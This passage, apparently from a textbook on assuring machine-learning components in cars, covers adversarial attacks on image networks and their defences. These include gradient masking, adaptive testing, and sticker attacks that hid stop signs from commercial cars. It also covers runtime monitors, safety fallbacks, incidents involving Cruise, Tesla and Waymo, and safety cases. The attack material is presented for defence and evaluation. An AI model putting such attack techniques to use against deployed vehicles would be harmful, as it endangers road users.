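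This guarantee covers very little on the road. An image the size of SMIRK's has over a million colour values. If an attacker changed them all equally, a total change of length 0.49 would shift each by about an eighth of one brightness level. If the attacker changed only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each value in it could shift by fewer than four levels, and a printed patch changes them by far more. A larger σ extends the certificate, but the added noise could hide a person 80 metres away, who is only about 19 pixels tall in SMIRK's images. At SMIRK's slowest measured speed, processing 1,000 noisy copies would take 52 seconds.

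### Detecting and cleaning altered images

Two kinds of defence work at run time without changing the network. One is designed to detect altered images, and the other to remove the alterations.

The most direct detector is a second network trained to tell altered images from ordinary ones. Other detectors use statistical differences between the two. A third approach is to change the image slightly and check whether the model's output changes. Mohseni and colleagues describe a detector that blurs the image slightly, since ordinary images usually keep their label when blurred and altered ones often don't. If the model being protected detects a pedestrian only in the blurred copy, something is probably wrong.

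Defenders can clean every image before it reaches the network, in the hope of destroying any adversarial alteration. Researchers have tried JPEG compression, smoothing filters and reducing the number of colour levels.

Many of these defences did well in their inventors' tests but were later defeated. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detection methods. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the image. They defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

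A defence can hide gradients without making a network safer. Suppose a cleaning step rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 140 and 141 both become 128, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. A standard gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow and stops. The tester records a success for the defence, though harmful alterations still exist. Changing 140 to 148 crosses a rounding boundary and raises the output from 128 to 160, so the cleaning step turns a change of 8 into a change of 32.

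Even a detector that resisted attack would raise mostly false alarms, because most cars will never meet an attacker.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Let A be the true robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. A test with particular attacks gives an accuracy a, and a proof gives a certified accuracy c. Then

c ≤ A ≤ a.

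The attack result a is an upper limit on A because an untried attack might succeed where the others failed. For the certified network above, AutoAttack gives 32.64% and the proof gives 32.24%, so A lies between them. Most defences have no proof, so c is zero and the only informative limit is a, which depends on how hard the testers tried to lower it. If an attack fails because it cannot find a gradient, a stays high and provides almost no information about A. Testers must therefore assume an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around the defence by an attacker who knows it.

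Four published defences on the RobustBench leaderboard keep at least 89% accuracy on ordinary images but less than 2% under attack. AutoAttack has also overestimated the robustness of some defences. One scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% after a further attack that used a related network, and another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore invites outside tests with adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's results show signs that it has overestimated a network's robustness.

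A carmaker can apply the same rule when a supplier offers a defence:

1. State which alterations the defence should withstand and what the attacker knows.
2. Run a standard set of attacks.
3. Give people who did not build the defence full access to it, and pay them to break it.
4. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.
5. Check the tests themselves. If accuracy stays high when the attacker may change the image without limit, the attack is faulty. The same is probably true if attackers with full access do worse than those without it.

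Testing against an attacker who knows the network is worthwhile even if a supplier objects that real attackers lack this knowledge, because anyone can buy the car and study it. Cars also stay on the road for many years, and a company cannot replace a network whose details have leaked as quickly as it can change a password. The supplier's objection does justify adding a second test in which the attacker has less access.

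### Why detection is not an easy way out

Detecting an adversarial input is not much easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that if a classifier with a detector is robust to alterations up to size ε, then it is possible in principle to build a classifier without a reject option that is equally robust up to ε/2.

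Given a possibly altered image z, the construction searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns its label. Suppose z came from a clean image x by an alteration of at most ε/2. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, and so at most ε from x. The original defence is robust up to ε, so the label of any accepted image within that distance of x is correct.

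The search would take far too long to run for this to yield a practical classifier, but the result is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a supplier says that its detector protects 90% of images in the ten-class task up to 16/255, that implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best on the leaderboard has 73.71%. The claim might still be true, since the implied classifier could never run in practice, but an error in the supplier's tests is more likely. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors, and the claims for 11 of them implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers.

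### Tests on commercial traffic-sign systems

Laboratory networks may be easier or harder to fool than the systems in real cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They used stickers from three published methods for hiding a sign, each in two versions developed on public networks without access to the cars' software. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park, in sunshine.

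In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect. In the other two, the same car missed the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar networks. The laboratory rates also did not predict which method would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while the method with the lowest, 18.9%, fooled one of them every time.

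These results are reassuring about copied attacks but not about determined attackers. The stickers were made without knowledge of the cars, so by the rule above the tests give only an upper limit on robustness. There were also only three runs, and a sticker that works 60% of the time would fail all three in about 6% of cases.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the low success rate. In three of the four models, a sign shown for one second and then hidden for a minute still registered when the car passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could store it. To plant a false sign, it has to work only once. If a car has m chances to store a sign and an attack succeeds at each with probability q, independently, the chances of success are

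hiding: q^m

planting: 1 − (1 − q)^m.

With q = 50% and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and planting one succeeds 97% of the time. A similar correction to laboratory results on six unfamiliar networks lowered the average success rate for hiding from 39.1% to 12.6%. For one of the methods, the corrected success rate for planting was 64.2%.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation. The car that twice missed the stop sign was one of the three with a memory, and no sticker worked on the car without one. The formula also assumes that the chances are independent, but a sticker that suits a particular network may work throughout the car's approach, and memory would then give little protection. Wang and colleagues did not test the cars with false signs, so their study does not show whether the cars are as vulnerable to them as the formula suggests.

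### When a vehicle maker should pay for this

A defence that makes ordinary errors more common can do more harm than good. Suppose a detector had the error rates of the networks in the leaderboard table. Replacing the ordinary network with the best robust one would raise the error rate on normal images by 1.1 percentage points and lower it on attacked images by 73.7 points. This would reduce the average error only if attackers had altered more than about 1.5% of all images. For the 2018 network, the threshold is about 15%. A car on an ordinary road is unlikely to meet attacks that often.

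Average error is a poor guide here, because an attacker chooses when and where the error happens. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the best network breaks even at about 0.015% of images. The decision therefore depends on how much harm an attacker could do and how easily.

Anyone can already sabotage a stop sign by pulling a bag over it, and human drivers would miss it too. An adversarial patch adds a new danger if people don't notice it, or if it works on every car that runs the same network. For a brake assistant like SMIRK, with an attentive driver, a team would probably save more people by first fixing ordinary misses, such as those of the construction worker. A driverless fleet has a stronger reason to defend against patches, since there is no driver to correct the error and one pattern could affect every vehicle. In both cases, it makes sense to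 consider the car's other sources of information before retraining the network, because they can make an attack harder without reducing the camera network's accuracy.

Adding radar can help because a printed pattern that deceives a camera doesn't remove a person from the radar signal, but the benefit depends on how the car combines the two sensors. SMIRK brakes only if both the radar and the camera network report something, so an attacker who wants to prevent braking has to fool only one of them. If either sensor alone could trigger braking, the attacker would have to fool both to hide a person but only one to cause ghost braking. Either rule therefore leaves one attack that requires fooling only one sensor, unless the car responds more carefully when the sensors disagree, such as by slowing down. Radar also doesn't help against attacks on speed-limit signs, because it can't read them.

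**Tracking over time.** Requiring more than one detection before the car stores a sign makes it harder for an attacker to plant a false sign but easier to hide a real one. Suppose the car has five independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a 20% probability of succeeding at each. If the car stores a sign after one detection, it accepts a false sign 67% of the time and misses a real sign the attacker is trying to hide 0.03% of the time. If it requires two detections, those rates are 26% and 0.7%. A team might keep the one-detection rule for stop signs, which are dangerous to miss, and require more evidence before accepting a higher speed limit.

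A car can use a map to identify a junction with a stop sign even if the camera sees none, and to question a motorway speed limit detected beside a school. The tests on commercial cars don't show how well this works, because they used temporary signs on a car-park roof, which no map would have included. Maps also go out of date when roadworks begin, so a car that always trusted the map over the camera would ignore genuine new signs. When the map and camera give different speed limits, it is safer for the car to obey the lower one until it has more evidence, although an attacker could then slow traffic with a false sign. Maps can't help the car detect pedestrians, because nobody can record their positions in advance.

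## What the system does when a monitor raises an alarm

An alarm protects people only if the car then responds safely and in time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor on a simulated car with a YOLO pedestrian detector. The monitor checked that the detector gave any pedestrian within 30 metres a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult runs, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. This result doesn't show how many collisions the alarms prevented. In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output for 12 images. The monitor detected the failure, but the car still needed a safe response to a person who was probably there and whom its camera couldn't see.

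Yang and Wang divide the possible responses into fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-degraded. A fail-safe system enters a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational one switches to a backup that can carry on, and a fail-degraded one continues with reduced performance, for instance at a lower speed. The choice depends on whether stopping is safe. A radiotherapy machine can switch off its beam, but a ventilator has to keep working and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

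### The time budget

The earlier formula linking speed v and braking a also gives the time budget for stopping before a hazard at distance d:

v(t_detect + t_decide + t_act) + v²/(2a) ≤ d,

where the three times are the delays in noticing the problem, choosing a response and getting the brakes to work. With the 24-metre braking distance from 70 km/h used earlier, the delays can add up to about 1.4 seconds if a person is standing 50 metres ahead. A monitor that waits for a third suspicious image uses 0.2 seconds. If the decision takes another 0.1 and the brakes 0.3, the car stops after about 35 metres. A driver who needs five seconds to take over can't help, because the car reaches the person after 2.6.

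When the alarm concerns the car's perception, as in fog, there may be no known hazard. The car's speed then has to allow for one that could appear at the edge of its detection range. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which the detector reliably finds people to 20 metres. With the same delays and a dry road, the formula gives a top speed of about 49 km/h. The team can calculate and store such limits in advance if it has measured the detection distance in fog.

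### Choosing a response

| Response | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last estimate | Immediate; bridges a gap of a few images | After one second, a runner may be 4 metres from the stored position |
| Use another sensor or channel | The car keeps its normal abilities | Both may fail for the same reason |
| Slow down | Going from 70 to 50 km/h halves the braking distance | The fault remains; a slow car is a hazard on a motorway |
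| Stop in lane | Simple; needs little information about the surroundings | Collisions from behind; blocked traffic and ambulances |
| Pull over | Clears the road | The car must steer and look around while something is wrong with it |
| Hand over to the driver | People can make sense of scenes that confuse the network | Takes seconds; the driver may be asleep |
| Ask a remote operator | Human judgement for a car without a driver | The car waits; many cars may ask at once |

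The responses work best in sequence. A car that loses track of a pedestrian can keep using the person's last known position for a few images while it eases off the accelerator, then brake harder if neither the camera nor the radar finds the person again. When errors are rare, most alarms may be false, so it makes sense to start with a mild response. Slowing at 1 m/s² for one second reduces speed by 3.6 km/h, while full braking reduces it by 29 km/h in the same time and may surprise the driver behind. The sequence only works if the early steps leave enough distance for the later ones.

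### A simple controller that overrules a learned one

Engineers have a standard design for using a component that they can't fully verify. Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the work, and a simple one that engineers can verify takes over when the complex one is about to leave the range of states from which the simple one can still recover. For a learned driving system, the design goes as follows:

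1. Define the states the car must never reach, such as contact with an obstacle.
2. Write a simple backup, for example "brake in the current lane", and verify it.
3. Work out from which speeds and distances the backup still avoids those states.
4. Before each learned command, predict where the car will be one cycle later. Allow the command only if the backup would still work from there.
5. Otherwise run the backup, and return control only after the situation has been safe for some time, so that the two controllers don't keep switching.

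Suppose the backup brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, so it needs 37.3 metres to stop from 70 km/h. The car is heading towards a stationary object, and the learned controller proposes to hold its speed, which would carry the car 1.9 metres per cycle. At 40 metres from the object, the checker allows this because 38.1 metres will remain. At 39 metres, only 37.1 would remain, so the checker triggers the backup, having left the learned controller unrestricted until almost the last safe moment.

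The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. On a slippery road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 69 metres to stop, so the checker would intervene far too late. The checker also needs the distance to the object. If that distance comes from the same detector that overlooked the object, the checker will approve every command.

### SafetyNet

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, tested a rule-based layer of this general kind at Level 5, Toyota's self-driving division at the time. Their planner was a neural network that had learned from 300 hours of human driving. It received the positions of other road users from the perception system and proposed a path. The layer then checked the path for three kinds of fault:

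- Movements that the car can't make, or can't make comfortably.
- Breaches of traffic rules, such as running a red light or leaving the road surface.
- Overlap with the predicted positions of other road users, or too small a gap in distance or time.

If a path failed, the layer generated alternatives that followed the lane, such as keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It applied the same checks to these and chose the acceptable one closest to the network's proposal.

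The researchers tested the planner with and without the layer on 80 hours of other recordings, split into 25-second scenes. The simulated car drove itself, and the other road users kept to their recorded paths but could brake or speed up to avoid it.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions (within 5 cm) | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
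| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer reduced collisions by 95%. Many of the planner's mistakes were simple geometric ones that a rule can handle, such as cutting corners or sometimes treating a bus as if it were the size of a car. With the layer, collisions were close to zero even for planners trained on very little data, which suggests that the layer was mainly responsible for avoiding them. But it also increased timid driving by 29.5%.

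At 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, the combination still collides once every 217 miles, so the 95% figure reflects how bad the planner was more than how safe the combination is. The test also couldn't reveal the most worrying errors, because the recordings contained only what the perception system had reported. A pedestrian it had missed was absent from the planner's input, the layer's checks and, it seems, the collision count. Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles on San Francisco streets with safety drivers, and the layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate, a car would have about an even chance of covering 150 miles without a collision, so the drive could not confirm the simulated result.

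One failure shows why the fourth step in the list above matters. The planner had brought the car close to the centre line, which the layer permitted. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the layer had no alternative that left a comfortable gap. Each path had passed the checks, but together the paths left too little room for the fallback.

Developers have since described similar designs, but with fewer numbers. In December 2025, Waymo wrote in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* that a separate layer on the car validates the paths its learned model generates. At the CES trade fair in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car that runs a learned driving model alongside a conventional system, with an evaluator that falls back on the conventional system when its confidence in the learned model is low. Neither account compares collisions with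 and without the check, so they are evidence that companies use the design but not of how much it helps.

### Two channels that fail together

Suppose a car has two channels for detecting pedestrians, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

(1/10,000)² = 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. Reliability engineers call this share β. The chance of a double failure is then about

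βλ + ((1 − β)λ)² = 0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005,

or 1 in 200,000, where λ is the failure rate of one channel. That is 500 times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. Making each channel ten times more reliable improves the result only tenfold if β stays the same. A third channel hardly helps at all if the shared causes disable it too. To get down to 1 in 10 million with these channels, the team would have to reduce β to about 0.09%, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure such a small share before release.

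Learned channels can fail together even without a common fault, because some cases are hard for every network. Suppose 2% of pedestrians are half hidden or wear unusual clothes, and each of two detectors misses 70% of these people and 0.6% of everyone else. Each misses 2% overall. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same person in 0.04% of cases. In fact, even if chance alone decides which of the hard cases each detector misses, they both miss

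0.02 × 0.7² + 0.98 × 0.006² ≈ 0.98%,

about 25 times as many. Training on similar data makes this worse. If neither training set contains wheelchair users, both networks lack the same knowledge, and they may copy the same labelling mistakes or start from the same pretrained model. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues found that image classifiers agreed with each other much more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

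Ordinary software can also have overlapping failures. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Having different teams build two channels therefore doesn't ensure that they fail independently. A laser that detects solid obstacles differs more from a neural network that uses camera images than a second such network does, though heavy fog can impair both. A team can estimate the overlap by running both channels on the same difficult recordings and counting how often both miss, instead of multiplying their error rates.

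### Cruise: a pull-over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to leave the traffic lane after one.

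Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, and here it worked as its designers intended. But the car chose it based on faulty information, because it had no reliable way to tell a minor scrape from a collision with a pedestrian. Moving to the kerb after a minor scrape protects the passengers and lets others pass, but a car that has hit a pedestrian must stay where it is.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that moving a car with someone trapped under it does 1,000 units of harm, and waiting in the lane carries an expected harm of 1 unit from traffic. Moving is then worse whenever the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 0.1%. After any contact with an unknown object, the car's system is very unlikely to have enough evidence to put the chance below that. The car should therefore stay still until a person has checked, except in places like railway crossings, where waiting could kill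 its passengers. Cruise changed its software to keep the car stationary in such a case. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), regulators revoked Cruise's permit after the accident, and the company eventually closed.

Each fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis. Like the analysis of the learned component, it should cover what happens if the car chooses that response based on wrong information.

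### Tesla: a warning that comes too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it and take over when needed. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and has since relied on cameras. It introduced software that is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 and moved it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle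 ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024 and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

These are allegations under investigation, and nine crashes without mileage don't give a rate. NHTSA suspects that the count is too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels prevented a uniform search for similar crashes. The pattern is still informative because the same poor visibility that hides the vehicle ahead can also go undetected by the software meant to notice it. Low sun may dazzle the driver as well, so the driver is not an independent backup either.

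NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asks Tesla for a time budget much like the one above. Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage FSD. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is false, but a driver who is looking elsewhere can miss it. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA has announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

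### What a driver can do as a fallback

Takeover studies measure how long drivers need to take back control from an automated system. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to do this when there was no emergency. When they had nothing else to do, the median time was about 4.6 seconds, and times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds. When they were reading, the median was about 6 seconds. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 89 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 500 metres in 26 seconds.

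*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a review of 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device. But a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still not know what is in front of the car. A team should therefore design for slow drivers and count a takeover as successful only if the driver avoids the hazard.

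Some drivers will not respond at all. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that in October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that it was active. If his account is right, the car also failed to detect that nobody was supervising, which is the purpose of its driver-monitoring system. A car that alerts its driver needs a fallback for when the driver does not respond, such as slowing down and stopping with its hazard lights on.

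Another option is to show drivers continuously how far they can trust the system. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) had people use a simulated self-driving car in snow. Those who could see a display of the car's uncertainty took control faster when needed, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the display is accurate. When a network is confidently wrong, the display shows high confidence, and a driver who relies on it is in a worse position than one who had been watching the road.

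### Waymo: when every car asks at once

A driverless car can request help from a remote operator instead. Waymo's staff answer the car's questions but don't normally steer it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog, and the cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

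Waymo stated in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stoppages with cars, since some cars stopped more than once. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires.

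Waiting for confirmation is a cautious response for one car at one junction. It fails when hundreds of cars need it for the same reason. Suppose 800 cars each ask a question after every two hours of driving, and an answer takes 30 seconds. On average, between three and four operators are busy, so a team of 20 seems ample. In a power cut, each car might ask after every five minutes of driving. Twenty operators can give 2,400 answers an hour, or three per car. Each car then gets an answer every 20 minutes, drives for five of them and stands still for the other 15. The company would need more than 70 operators to keep the cars moving. (These figures are invented; Waymo's are not public in the sources above.)

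Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators may have to free them in a certain order. This is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The final fallback also required a choice between pulling over and returning to the depots. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. In messages quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Waymo's chief executive told the mayor that pulling over was sometimes better than driving back through the congestion. The mayor had written to her at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine.

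Waymo later updated its software to make its cars cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of questions but also removes a human check, so the company needs evidence that the cars' decisions are good enough. The update addressed only one cause of mass stoppages. In November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company again paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

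### Planning remote help for the worst day

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters after the power cut that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help, but a company can't keep 70 operators on standby for an event that happens once in several years. It can also reduce the peak in requests. One answer could cover a whole class of questions, for example "the lights are out in this district, so treat them all as four-way stops". Operators could deal first with cars that block a junction or a fire station. Each request also needs a time limit, after which the car should stop waiting and, for example, turn off the main road and park.

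The limit matters because the connection can fail. A power cut or an earthquake may disable mobile-phone masts along with the traffic lights, so that the cars' requests for help and the operators' instructions don't get through. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the same report that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A company could start by simulating its whole fleet with a third of the signals dark and the network down, and counting how many cars would block an ambulance. Staff and firefighters would then have to practise the same situation on real streets, since people have to move any cars the software leaves stranded.

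## Arguing for release, watching operation and changing the model

Before a car with a learned component goes on the road, somebody has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning so that others can check it. It starts from a claim, such as "the component misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres", and cites evidence, such as a test report. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are statements that the argument relies on without proving.

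### One branch of SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues drew SMIRK's case as a set of diagrams that break each claim into narrower ones, supported by 34 documents and data sets. One branch runs as follows:

1. The pedestrian-recognition component meets the safety requirements that engineers assigned to it, within the operating domain.
2. The trained model meets the more specific requirements derived from these.
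3. In particular, it recognises pedestrians well enough.
4. It meets the numerical limits, including the 7% limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres.
5. It meets those limits on the verification data.
6. The evidence is a test result: 2,927 misses in 92,592 images, or 3.2%.

The step from the fifth claim to the fourth needs three more claims. The testers must have worked independently of the developers, the verification data must be sufficient to test the intent of the requirements, and the test platform must represent the one in use. The last claim is easy to support because SMIRK runs only in a simulator, but it would not hold if someone installed SMIRK in a real car.

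The weakest claim is that the verification data are sufficient. They show three human figures, and the component missed an estimated 9% of the nearby images of one, the construction worker. The 3.2% average is correct, but it doesn't support the claim that SMIRK recognises people of any appearance.

The top claim depends on all the claims below it being true. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A long case with a few doubtful steps can therefore be much weaker than it appears from any single page.

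Reviewers should also recalculate results, because some errors can be found only by checking the numbers. For example, one of SMIRK's tables gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres and another gives 2,927. The component missed 2,972 pedestrians within 80 metres, 45 of them beyond 50 metres, so 2,927 is right and the other figure is a harmless misprint.

The companies in the project did not want their names on anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this also weakens their study. In a product, a reviewer needs to know who made each decision and whether that person was qualified to make it.

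### What to ask of the evidence

Each of the four safety strategies supplies a different kind of evidence. The examples below come from SMIRK.

| Strategy | Evidence | Claim it can support | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Operation only in daylight and up to 70 km/h | The excluded hazards do not arise | What enforces the limits, and who protects pedestrians outside them? |
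| Safety margin | A 3.2% miss rate against a limit of 7% | The miss rate could double without breaking the limit | Is there a margin for every group, and where does the limit come from? |
| Safe fail | The anomaly detector rejected every cube and pyramid | Unfamiliar objects do not cause braking | How many people does it reject, and what does the car do then? |
| Procedural safeguards | Inspection records and a separate test team | Other people have looked for mistakes | Who were they, and what did they find? |

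Evidence for one claim can count against another. In SMIRK's safety case, the acceptable response to a rejected image is not to brake and to leave the car to the driver. This supports the claim about ghost braking, but the safety cage also adds missed detections, 92% of which involve the construction worker. A reviewer who checked the two claims separately might accept both.

The reviewer also needs a definition of "acceptably safe". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the principles that developers use under ISO 21448. One requires the new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, another requires its benefits to outweigh any new risks, and a third requires the developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Developers then divide the overall target into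 separate targets for classes of scenario. Otherwise, a car that drove worse than people near school buses could still meet the overall target if it drove much better than them on ordinary streets.

### Assurance 2.0 and AMLAS

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they tend to collect evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, tries to correct this with defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The team must answer each defeater with evidence or record it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, one defeater would be "the anomaly detector rejects people in work clothes". The team could test twenty figures in different work clothes, change the detector, or state that such people have less protection.

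*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to cars in which one learned system does the driving. The researchers come from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve. They divide the work into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment) and examine each under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

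They criticise AMLAS for concentrating on development, for demanding evidence that is expensive to produce, and for relying on manual work. The first criticism is fair, since AMLAS ends with integration tests, but it is deliberately limited to the learned component. It also gives much more specific advice than Assurance 2.0 on what to require of training data or a trained model. A team could use AMLAS to produce the evidence for the component, and Assurance 2.0 to challenge the resulting argument and connect it to the rest of the vehicle.

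Chen and colleagues present their headings as a way to make a case complete. A checklist can reveal an empty "environment" section, but not that somebody forgot to include reflective jackets in it. It also helps to leave gaps visible. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) presents an argument about language models that steer cars and marks the branches for which existing solutions are incomplete. This is more useful to a reviewer than a diagram where every branch ends in a document.

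### Checking the assumptions in operation

After release, the team can test the assumptions of the case against what happens on the road. Schubert and colleagues describe attaching a measurable indicator to each claim, so that a bad reading points to the part of the argument that has failed. For a system like SMIRK in a real car, some indicators could be:

| Assumption | Indicator | If it fails |
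|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians move at less than 15 km/h | Share of radar tracks of people above that speed | Revise the domain and the braking calculation |
| The driver will brake if the system doesn't | Share of dangerous encounters in which the driver brakes in time | Tighten the limit on misses |
| The safety cage rarely rejects people | Share of people in a labelled sample of rejected images | Retune or replace the anomaly detector |
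| Road images resemble the test images | Brightness, weather and rejection rate compared with the test set | Collect and label new images |

The team can't label every image, so it has to sample. Near misses, such as hard braking or a person the camera detects very late, deserve the most attention, but a sample of near misses alone leaves out errors that weren't flagged. Suppose a fleet records 100,000 encounters with pedestrians and flags 200 as near misses. Reviewers examine all 200 and find 40 detection failures. They also examine 1,000 of the other 99,800 at random and find one. That suggests about 100 failures among the unflagged encounters, compared with 40 among the flagged ones. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 560, but without the random sample the team would have put the total at 40.

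Drift tests look for gradual change. Engineers often use a cumulative sum, which reacts faster than an average since release:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k),

where x_t is today's value and k is a little above the normal one. Suppose the monitor normally rejects 2% of images and the team sets k at 2.5%, with an alarm when S reaches 3 percentage points. On normal days S stays at zero. If the rejection rate rises to 3.5%, S grows by one point a day and the alarm goes off on the third day. After 100 normal days, the average since release would need another 50 days just to reach 2.5%.

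Such an alarm doesn't show that the detector is making more errors, and a new fashion for reflective jackets might cause misses without changing any daily average.

### Failure estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate, continually updated estimate for each situation in the operating domain, such as rain at night. Developers can run the component in shadow mode, where it processes real images but doesn't control the car, and count its successes and failures. With r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated success rate and its uncertainty are

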